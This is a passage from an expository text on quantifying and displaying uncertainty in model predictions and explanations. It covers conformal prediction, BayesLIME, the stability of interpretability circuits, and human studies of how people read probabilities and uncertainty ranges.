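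The prediction is uncertain for two reasons. Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes, and more data would not remove this noise. The training data may also include too few applicants like her, in which case more data would help. The numbers are uncertain because of how the analyst calculated them, so the +0.2 might change with a different random sample, random seed or replacement value for income. The label is uncertain because the score for "unstable finances" might mostly reflect how often people switch banks.

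### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses doubt about a prediction by returning a set of possible answers instead of one. Its attraction, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that it makes no assumptions about the model and few about the data. To get sets that contain the right species of bird 90% of the time, an analyst can do the following:

1. She sets aside 19 labelled photographs that the model did not train on.
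2. She gives each photograph a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct species.
3. She sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest as the threshold. The position is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *n* is the number of photographs and *α* is the permitted error rate. Here it is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
4. For a new photograph, she lists every species whose score is no higher than the threshold.

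Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every species with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns 55% to "northern cardinal", 35% to "summer tanager" and 10% to everything else, the set contains both named species.

The proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates, uses only the order of the scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The set contains the correct species whenever that score is among the lowest 18, so the probability that it does is 18/20, or 90%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also gives an upper limit on this probability of 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), or 95% in this case. With only eight photographs, the method would need the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The threshold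 is then infinite, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, and the set includes every species.

The 90% is an average over new cases. If a bank's sets contain the right answer for 95% of homeowners and 70% of renters, and 80% of customers own their homes, the average is still 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

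The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, although a bank has only one. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve gives true coverage below 80%. A larger set makes this much less likely. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the procedure can, with high probability, achieve coverage for the particular calibration set used.

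The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example because a recession has begun. A set with two species doesn't show whether the photograph is blurred or the model was trained on too few tanagers. It also doesn't explain why either species is in the set.

### Which inputs make a prediction uncertain

An analyst can also divide the model's uncertainty, instead of its score, among the inputs. Suppose a bank trains three models, each with a starting value of 0.5, on different samples of its customers.

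| Model | Credit for income | Credit for debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Second | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Income affects every score, but all the disagreement comes from debt. The bank could therefore reduce its uncertainty by collecting more data on customers with similar debts.

When both credits vary, the analyst also has to know whether they vary together:

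Var(score) = Var(income credit) + Var(debt credit) + 2 Cov(income credit, debt credit)

If the models that give income more credit also give debt a larger negative credit, the covariance is negative and the differences partly cancel. Effects that involve pairs of inputs like this are called second-order. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) cites work by Bley and colleagues (2024) that explains predictive uncertainty through second-order attribution. In the three-model example, the calculation covers only disagreement between models, so it leaves out noise in whether people repay and any mistake that all three models share.

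### Intervals for LIME

LIME's coefficients have a sampling error, like the results of an opinion poll. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, calculate this error with a version called BayesLIME. It assumes that the model's output for an altered copy *z* is

*f*(*z*) = *φ* · *z* + *ε*, where *ε* has variance *σ*²/*π*(*z*)

Here *φ* is the list of coefficients, *π*(*z*) is LIME's weight for the copy, and *ε* is the part of the output that the linear model does not capture. BayesLIME starts with almost no assumption about the values of *φ* and *σ*² and updates their probabilities using the observed outputs. This gives each coefficient a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on LIME's usual estimate. The middle 95% of that distribution is the 95% credible interval.

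In one example from criminal justice data, the intervals after 100 altered copies overlapped too much to tell which feature was most important, but after 2,000 copies it was clearly "Female".

The intervals can also determine how many copies to make. The analyst starts with a small number *S*, chooses an acceptable margin *W*, and calculates how many more she needs:

*G* = 4*s*² / [*π̄* · (*W*/1.96)²] − *S*

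Here *s*² is the average weighted squared error of the linear model so far, *π̄* is the average weight of a copy, and 1.96 is the value for 95% intervals. Slack and colleagues call *W* the interval's width, but here it is the distance from the centre to either end. If *S* is 200, *s*² is 0.05, *π̄* is 0.5 and *W* is 0.05, she needs 415 more copies. Halving *W* to 0.025 raises this to 2,259, because the total number of copies has to quadruple. For pictures of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so a single default number of copies would be too many for some pictures and too few for others.

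Instead of drawing its copies at random, BayesLIME can also favour those whose outputs the current linear model predicts with the least certainty. On pictures of French bulldogs, its measure of explanation quality settled within a couple of hundred runs of the classifier, compared with over 1,000 for random copies.

Slack and colleagues checked whether intervals calculated from 100 copies contained the coefficients calculated from 10,000. Depending on the data, the intervals contained them 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME, and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP, the Bayesian version of Kernel SHAP. The intervals therefore predict well what the same method would calculate from far more copies. The test didn't compare the coefficients with anything outside the method.

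*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) describes another approach, CXPlain, which trains a separate model to produce explanations. CXPlain estimates their uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on new samples drawn from the data with replacement.

### How much circuits vary

A circuit usually appears as a single diagram with no margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that it is an estimate from a sample of prompts. To score a link *e* between two components, researchers run the model on a prompt *x*, replace the link's value with the one from an altered prompt *x′*, and measure the change in the output, *S*(*e*, *x*, *x′*). They want the average over all relevant prompts,

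*μ<sub>e</sub>* = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x′*)]

but can only average over the prompts they have. They then keep the links with the highest scores, so a small change in a score can move a link in or out of the circuit.

In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a link's exact effect was often about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues then built circuits for three simple language tasks in three models and compared them by the Jaccard index, the number of links two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

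| What varied | Average overlap | Predictions on which circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.561 means about 72% of the links in each also appear in the other. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

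The analyst's settings also affected the circuits found. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit was below 0.1. Many of these circuits had fewer than 30 links, and some had fewer than ten, so a few changes could lower the overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also warn that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since some of the instability may come from small samples or poor approximations.

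*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces one source of variation with a better score. The existing method applies integrated gradients to activations, multiplying each activation's total change by the average slope. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in a first step, where the slope is 1, and by 0.1 in a second, where the slope is 5. The existing method multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope of 3 and gets 3, but the output changes by only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's slope and gets 1.4. Across different samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with the existing method, and often more.

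Wording still affected the circuits found with better scoring. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups' circuits shared almost no links. Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing links, which could hide such a division and may explain why they found high overlap for paraphrases. An interval around the average could then describe a circuit that the model uses for neither template.

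The measure of quality also produces some of the apparent variation. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as |1 − *Q*<sub>circuit</sub>/*Q*<sub>model</sub>|, where *Q* is how far the output moves when the original prompt replaces the altered one. If the model's output moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, a gap of 0.05 gives an unfaithfulness of 5, whereas if they move by 0.8 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.25. Most of the extreme scores came from prompts on which the model's own output barely moved.

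Parekh measures how much a circuit depends on the settings used in pruning, the step in which an analyst removes weak links from an attribution graph. The method prunes one graph at several settings and records each link's survival rate, so a link that survives six of nine settings gets 0.67. With nine settings, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was only 0.33 for a Gemma model and 0.35 for a Llama model. However, the survival rate is not the probability that a link is real. In a test on 20 prompts with three settings, it correlated only weakly (0.29) with the estimated effect of removing the link.

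Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a frequency. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability *p*, finds a circuit, and repeats this 1,000 times. It accepts a component if the votes show, with high confidence, that the component would appear in more than a share *τ* of such circuits. It rejects a component that would be absent from more than that share, and abstains on the rest. Accepted and rejected components keep their status if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples:

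*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

With their usual settings for images (*p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95), *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. Larger datasets allowed guarantees for up to 59 changes.

A stable circuit can still misrepresent the network. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so the crocodile circuit would have scored 100% even if it labelled every picture "crocodile". Even if the circuits recognise the animals well, they don't explain why the network gets most of these pictures wrong.

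### Doubt about labels

In a concept bottleneck model, the score for a concept can serve as a probability. If the model scores "crest" at 0.7 for many photographs, about 70% of those birds should have crests. Mirhaji and colleagues cite probabilistic bottleneck models, which carry this uncertainty through to the final decision. Suppose a bird counts as a cardinal if it has a crest and red plumage, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. If the two are independent, the probability of "cardinal" is 0.63, whereas rounding both to "yes" would raise it to 1.

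These probabilities measure uncertainty about whether a crest is present, not about whether the detector responds to crests. If every crested bird in the data is red, a detector that responds to redness could give accurate probabilities for "crest" until a crested bird of another colour appears.

A latent's description also has sampling error in its score on new passages. A description that is right about 18 of 20 passages scores 90%, but a 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. If it is right about 180 of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. When researchers choose the best descriptions from a million, some will have scored well by luck, so the chosen descriptions need a second test on fresh passages. Testing on more passages can't show whether the network uses the latent.

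FLUENT, the method that chooses among experts' rules for an image, combines doubt about labels and concepts in one number. Mirhaji and colleagues give each rule *r* the weight

*w*(*r*) = P(predicted label | label of *r*) × Σ Π P(detector's reading | true state) · P(true state)

The product runs over the concepts in the rule, and the sum runs over every combination of true states that satisfies the rule. Dividing the result by the total weight of all the rules gives the confidence.

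Suppose the two rules are "bumblebees are fuzzy" and "sweat bees are not fuzzy", and half of all bees are fuzzy. The classifier predicts "bumblebee", as it does for 90% of bumblebees and 10% of sweat bees. The detector outputs "not fuzzy", as it does for 30% of fuzzy bees and 95% of the others. The weights are 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 for the bumblebee rule and 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.0475 for the sweat bee rule. FLUENT therefore chooses the bumblebee rule with 74% confidence, even though the detector's output was "not fuzzy".

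The confidence could be too high. For one network, it averaged 0.967 on bee photographs, but the chosen rule matched the expected one only 85.8% of the time. Mirhaji and colleagues note that rules with different numbers of concepts use different evidence, which can favour short rules. FLUENT also assumes that exactly one of the supplied rules is true, so the confidences for a photograph of a wasp would still add up to 100%.

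### Narrow intervals around unfaithful explanations

A precise estimate can mislead, as it does for the sentiment model that scores "not bad" at 0.4. If BayesLIME weights all altered copies equally, it gives "not" a coefficient of 0.4 and "bad" a coefficient of 0. With 10,000 copies, the 95% interval for "bad" runs from about −0.01 to +0.01. Yet removing "bad" from "not bad" lowers the sentiment model's score by 0.6. The interval reflects uncertainty about which linear model fits best, but no linear model fits well here.

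More copies would only narrow the interval. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients shrinks to zero, while the error term *ε* converges to the linear model's misfit. In this example, the linear model is off by 0.3 for every combination of the two words. Reporting this error beside the coefficients would warn the reader about the misfit.

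To measure the error with the conformal procedure, an analyst could use the explanation to predict the model's output for 19 new altered copies and take the 18th smallest error as a margin. For the sentiment model, the margin would be 0.3, no matter how narrow the coefficients' intervals were. It would hold on average for further copies made in the same way, but not for every possible input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that circuits checked only on sampled inputs were much less robust than circuits verified over the whole surrounding region. Verification took longer, and Anani and colleagues note that it has so far been limited to small models.

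The interval would also have to include the analyst's choices. Hu and colleagues note that the results of swapping activations can vary with how researchers alter the prompt and which metric they use. Suppose the credit for income averages 0.20 with one replacement value for debt and 0.30 with another, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across random samples in each case. Treating the two as equally likely gives

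total variance = variance within each choice + variance between choices = 0.0001 + 0.0025 = 0.0026

The standard deviation becomes 0.05, five times the value for either choice alone.

This calculation makes sense for arbitrary choices, such as a random seed or a pruning threshold. Other choices change the question the explanation answers. For example, replacing an applicant's debt with that of an average customer or that of people on similar incomes changes whom she is compared with. Two narrow intervals, each labelled with its comparison, would be more useful to her than one wide interval covering both.

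## Which displays of uncertainty people understand

If a bank tells a loan applicant that her income contributed +0.2 to her score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.4, the interval helps her only if she understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how well people understand randomness and measures of uncertainty. Psychologists already had part of an answer from decades of testing how people reason from probabilities.

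### Percentages and counts

A standard test problem concerns breast cancer screening. Of the women who take part at age forty, 1% have cancer. The test detects 80% of the cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Participants have to work out the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Bayes' theorem gives

P(cancer, given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

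Many people expect this figure to be far higher. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites a report that 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

The same facts are easier to use as counts. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so 8 of about 103 positive results are correct. A reader can ignore the 1% because the counts already reflect how rare the cancer is. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

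Users of explanations can face the same problem. Suppose 1% of the messages sent to a chatbot are harmful, and an analyst uses one latent of a sparse autoencoder to find them. If the latent activates on 80% of harmful messages and 9.6% of harmless ones, only about 8 of every 103 messages it flags are harmful. An analyst who knows only the 80% figure may expect far more of the flagged messages to be harmful.

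Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the two formats on 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked through 15 problems, then worked through them again a week later in different versions. The full versions gave all three facts, while the short versions gave only the two figures needed for the answer, such as the 8 and the 103. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the written working followed Bayes' theorem, but they forgave slips in the final division.

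With the full versions, students solved 46% of the problems when they saw counts and 16% when they saw probabilities. With the short versions, they solved 50% with counts and 28% with probabilities. Many students therefore got the answer wrong even when they only had to divide 8 by 103. Some gave the 0.8% chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive, and others repeated the 80%.

A second experiment, with 15 students, helps explain why counts are easier. Half the problems gave percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with cancer", and half gave probabilities for one person. The students solved 60 of about 540 problems with group percentages and 66 of about 540 with probabilities for one person. Referring to a group was therefore not enough to help, at least when the question still asked about one person.

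Later studies confirm that counts help, but the success rates vary widely. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested the formats on managers, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* added tree diagrams, which split the 1,000 women into branches. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 90 results from 30 papers. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the averages from that meta-analysis.

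| Study | Correct with probabilities or percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, full versions | 16% | 46% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, short versions | 28% | 50% |
| Managers | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, diagram only | 22% | 60% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

The students in Salzburg may have done better than average because they had plenty of time. They spent an average of 73 minutes on the first session, and the researchers asked them to write down their reasoning. The three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* used only counts, and just 14 to 17% of answers were correct, in line with earlier online studies. A person glancing at an explanation on a screen is probably more like these participants than the Salzburg students.

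To find out why most people fail even with counts, Weber and colleagues asked participants to write out their solutions. Many had converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem harder again. Weber and colleagues suggest that school mathematics trains people to do this. A bank that prints "8 of 103" therefore can't be sure that a customer will reason with those counts.

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer problem. But training, diagrams and skill with numbers all improve performance, even when the problem uses probabilities. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, conclude that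 counts are one aid among several and that people can learn other ways to solve such problems, and they propose comparing experts with novices to find out how. A review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, found less consistent results for diagrams than the tree study alone would suggest.

All these problems require people to combine several numbers, so they don't show that "7 of 10 applicants like you repay" is easier to understand than "a 70% chance of repaying" when the reader has nothing to calculate. But the first wording has the advantage of naming the group that the figure describes.

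### Intervals, dots and animation

An interval doesn't show how probable the values inside it are. Suppose the bank's estimate for the income credit has a bell-shaped distribution centred on +0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.59. It includes zero, so the applicant learns that income might have counted against her, but not how likely that is.

A quantile dotplot shows the same distribution as a fixed number of equally likely dots, turning probabilities into counts much as natural frequencies do. With twenty dots, each stands for a 5% chance. Three would lie below zero, so she could count them and estimate a chance of about 15% that the credit is negative (the exact figure is 16%).

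A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one value drawn at random from the distribution, perhaps +0.31, then +0.05, then −0.08. In about one frame in six, the bar for income would point the other way. Animation can also show whether two credits vary together. The table gives three equally likely estimates of the credits for income and savings.

| Estimate | Income | Savings |
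|---|---|---|
| First | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Second | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Third | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The error bars for income's credit (0.2 to 0.4) and savings' credit (0.1 to 0.3) would overlap, so a viewer might conclude that savings could matter more than income. In an animation, both bars would grow and shrink together, with income always 0.1 higher.

According to *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), Matthew Kay and colleagues found that quantile dotplots helped people perceive probabilities and make decisions, and other researchers found that hypothetical outcome plots helped people understand random events. Neither finding concerns attributions. An explanation with five credits would need five dotplots or five moving bars, which is a lot to take in at once.

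### Prediction sets as advice

A prediction set, such as "northern cardinal or summer tanager", expresses doubt without giving a probability for each answer. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether such sets help people. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence, such as a politician or a company.

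For each task, one group had no help, a second always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set, which was short when the model's confidence was high and longer when it was low. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was. Any difference between the second and third groups therefore came from the length of the sets, which varied and was shorter on average than that of the lists.

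People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three-label lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given the lists. They also did better than people given no help. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single label. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

Participants were free to choose an answer that the model had not suggested. The table shows how often they followed its suggestions.

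| Task | Average size of conformal set | Stated chance that it contains the answer | Answers chosen from the conformal set | Answers chosen from the three-label list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may better communicate when to trust them, because people relied on them about as often as the stated figure justified. But if a set contains the right answer 92% of the time and a person can't tell when it doesn't, she will usually do best by always choosing from it rather than matching her reliance to the stated figure. Other researchers have proposed restricting experts to choices in the set.

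On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with the sets, although the sets did improve people's accuracy. On emotions, the model was right 67.2% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than people with the sets. For some objects that the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries, people with the sets tended to do worse than people without help.

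The stated figure could also mislead, because it is an average over all the sets. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the longer sets. If it doesn't, a person who sees the same figure beside every set would trust the longer ones too much. Participants in the experiment learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out how far to trust the sets, but a loan officer may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

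The experiment had no group that saw a single answer with a confidence score, so it doesn't show whether sets are better than probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined. For example, a doctor might see the set "harmless mole or melanoma" whether the probability of melanoma is 10% or 45%, though she might wait in the first case and operate in the second.

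Confidence scores also have problems. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Brian Lim and Anind Dey in which low uncertainty raised people's trust in a system and high uncertainty lowered it, even when the system had behaved correctly. They also cite one study in which showing uncertainty made people faster when the uncertainty was low, and another in which it slowed them down.

### Uncertainty on the attributions themselves

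Sets and confidence scores show uncertainty about a prediction, but at least one experiment has tested displays of uncertainty about the explanation's own units. Wang and colleagues asked people to accept or reject wines with the help of a model that scored each wine from 0 to 100 using five chemical properties. Wines that deserved a score above 50 counted as good. LIME attributed part of the model's score to each property.

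The doubt came from the measurements. If a reading *x* could be off by *ε*, and LIME's linear model multiplies it by *w*, the credit is

*w* · (*x* ± *ε*)

If the weight is 3 and the reading is 2 ± 0.5, the credit is 6 ± 1.5. The researchers estimated this uncertainty by drawing many plausible readings and calculating the credit for each. BayesLIME measures a different uncertainty, sampling error, which remains even when every reading is exact.

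Participants used two of five versions of the system. One had no explanation. The others were:

- **Baseline:** ordinary LIME credits.
- **Show:** the same credits, each with its uncertainty.
- **Suppress:** credits from a version of LIME with a penalty for relying on uncertain readings.
- **Both:** suppressed credits with their remaining uncertainty.

In one example, the alcohol reading was uncertain by one percentage point, and suppression reduced alcohol's credit from +2.5 to +1.3. The credits for more certain properties changed to compensate, and sulphur dioxide's rose from +0.9 to +1.4. Participants could see the original credits by hovering over the display.

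The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom judged 15 wines per version. They took 18.3 seconds per wine with the "show" version, about 20% longer than the 15.3 seconds they took with the baseline. They judged 12.0 of the 15 wines correctly with the "show" version and 12.6 with the baseline, a difference that was not significant. The "show" version also did not significantly change their trust in the system or how helpful they found it.

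With suppressed credits, people judged about 13.9 wines correctly and were no slower than with the baseline. The improvement over the baseline is significant according to the paper's text, but not according to its summary table. The increase in trust is clearer, from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". Adding the remaining uncertainty to the suppressed credits made little difference.

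These results don't show that people ignore uncertainty. The baseline already displayed the uncertainty of the readings and of the total score, so the "show" version only added a breakdown of that uncertainty. The wines were also borderline cases with very uncertain scores, and an extra range could seldom resolve such cases.

### How people misread the ranges

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they used the displays. Many said the ranges on the credits helped them understand the system. One had thought the uncertainty of the total score was a random estimate until she saw which properties it came from. But several used the ranges in ways the numbers didn't justify.

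One participant counted the same uncertainty twice. He saw a total score with a range of ±1.9, noticed that the separate credits also had large ranges, and increased his estimate of the uncertainty, although the ranges on the credits were only a breakdown of the ±1.9. Another participant was puzzled that the ranges on the credits didn't add up to the range on the total. For independent errors, the squares of the ranges add up, so ranges of ±3 and ±4 give a total of ±5, not ±7. A reader who has just learned to add up the credits has to use a different rule for their ranges.

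Some people looked at only one end of a range, which led them towards opposite decisions from the same display. Two subtracted the uncertainty to be safe and lowered their scores, while another added it and accepted a borderline wine because its score might be above 50.

One participant used a range to defend what she already believed. Her background information suggested that a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the model gave it a credit of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She concluded that the credit could be positive and raised her estimate of the wine's score by one point. The credit could indeed have been positive, but it was no more likely to be near the top of the range than near the bottom.

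These are individual cases from a small group, so they don't show how common each mistake is. They suggest that a designer should test what people conclude from a range, not just ask whether they find it helpful.

### Whether to show uncertainty at all

The best argument for always showing uncertainty is that a number shown without it looks exact. Even if a second run of LIME could reverse the order of two credits, a person who sees only the first run has no reason to doubt the order. A designer who hides the uncertainty decides how much doubt matters without knowing what the reader will use the explanation for. The results for prediction sets support this argument, since people made better choices when the length of the list reflected the model's confidence.

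The wine experiment supports the opposite view, since the ranges took time to read and didn't improve decisions. Extra definitions similarly slowed people down in the experiments with alien recipes. Some people also find uncertainty hard to tolerate. Wang and colleagues report that participants who tolerated it better gave scores closer to the system's when they saw the ranges.

Showing uncertainty can also make readers trust an explanation too much. BayesLIME can put a narrow interval around a misleading credit, as it does for "bad" in the review that contains "not bad". If low uncertainty raises trust, as Lim and Dey found, the narrow interval would make readers more confident in that credit.

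Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose which explanation to show. Slack and colleagues calculated several explanations for each of 15 pictures of handwritten digits, using different numbers of altered copies of the picture. For BayesLIME they kept the explanation with the least uncertainty, and for ordinary LIME the one that best matched the classifier. They then hid the parts of each picture that the chosen explanation marked as important and asked 31 people with a background in computer science, who saw no measure of uncertainty, to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's choices and 25.7% with LIME's, which suggests that BayesLIME had found more informative parts. However, the test measures which parts people need to recognize a digit, and the classifier may have relied on others.

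Suppressing uncertain credits also avoids showing the reader a range, but it changes what the explanation describes. If the model added 2.5 points for the alcohol reading it received, a credit of 1.3 understates that contribution. Wang and colleagues reply that the real value may differ from the reading, and they found in simulations that suppression can make explanations more faithful on average across plausible readings. An inspector who wants to know what to expect from similar wines might prefer the suppressed credit, while one looking for a fault in the model needs the original.

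The rise in trust is also hard to count as a benefit, because the researchers chose wines that the model had scored accurately. They did not test whether people would still notice an inaccurate score after suppression made the explanation look more certain. The task also left out one of the most practical uses for a range on a credit. An inspector who sees that most of the doubt comes from alcohol could measure the alcohol again, but the participants could only accept or reject the wine.
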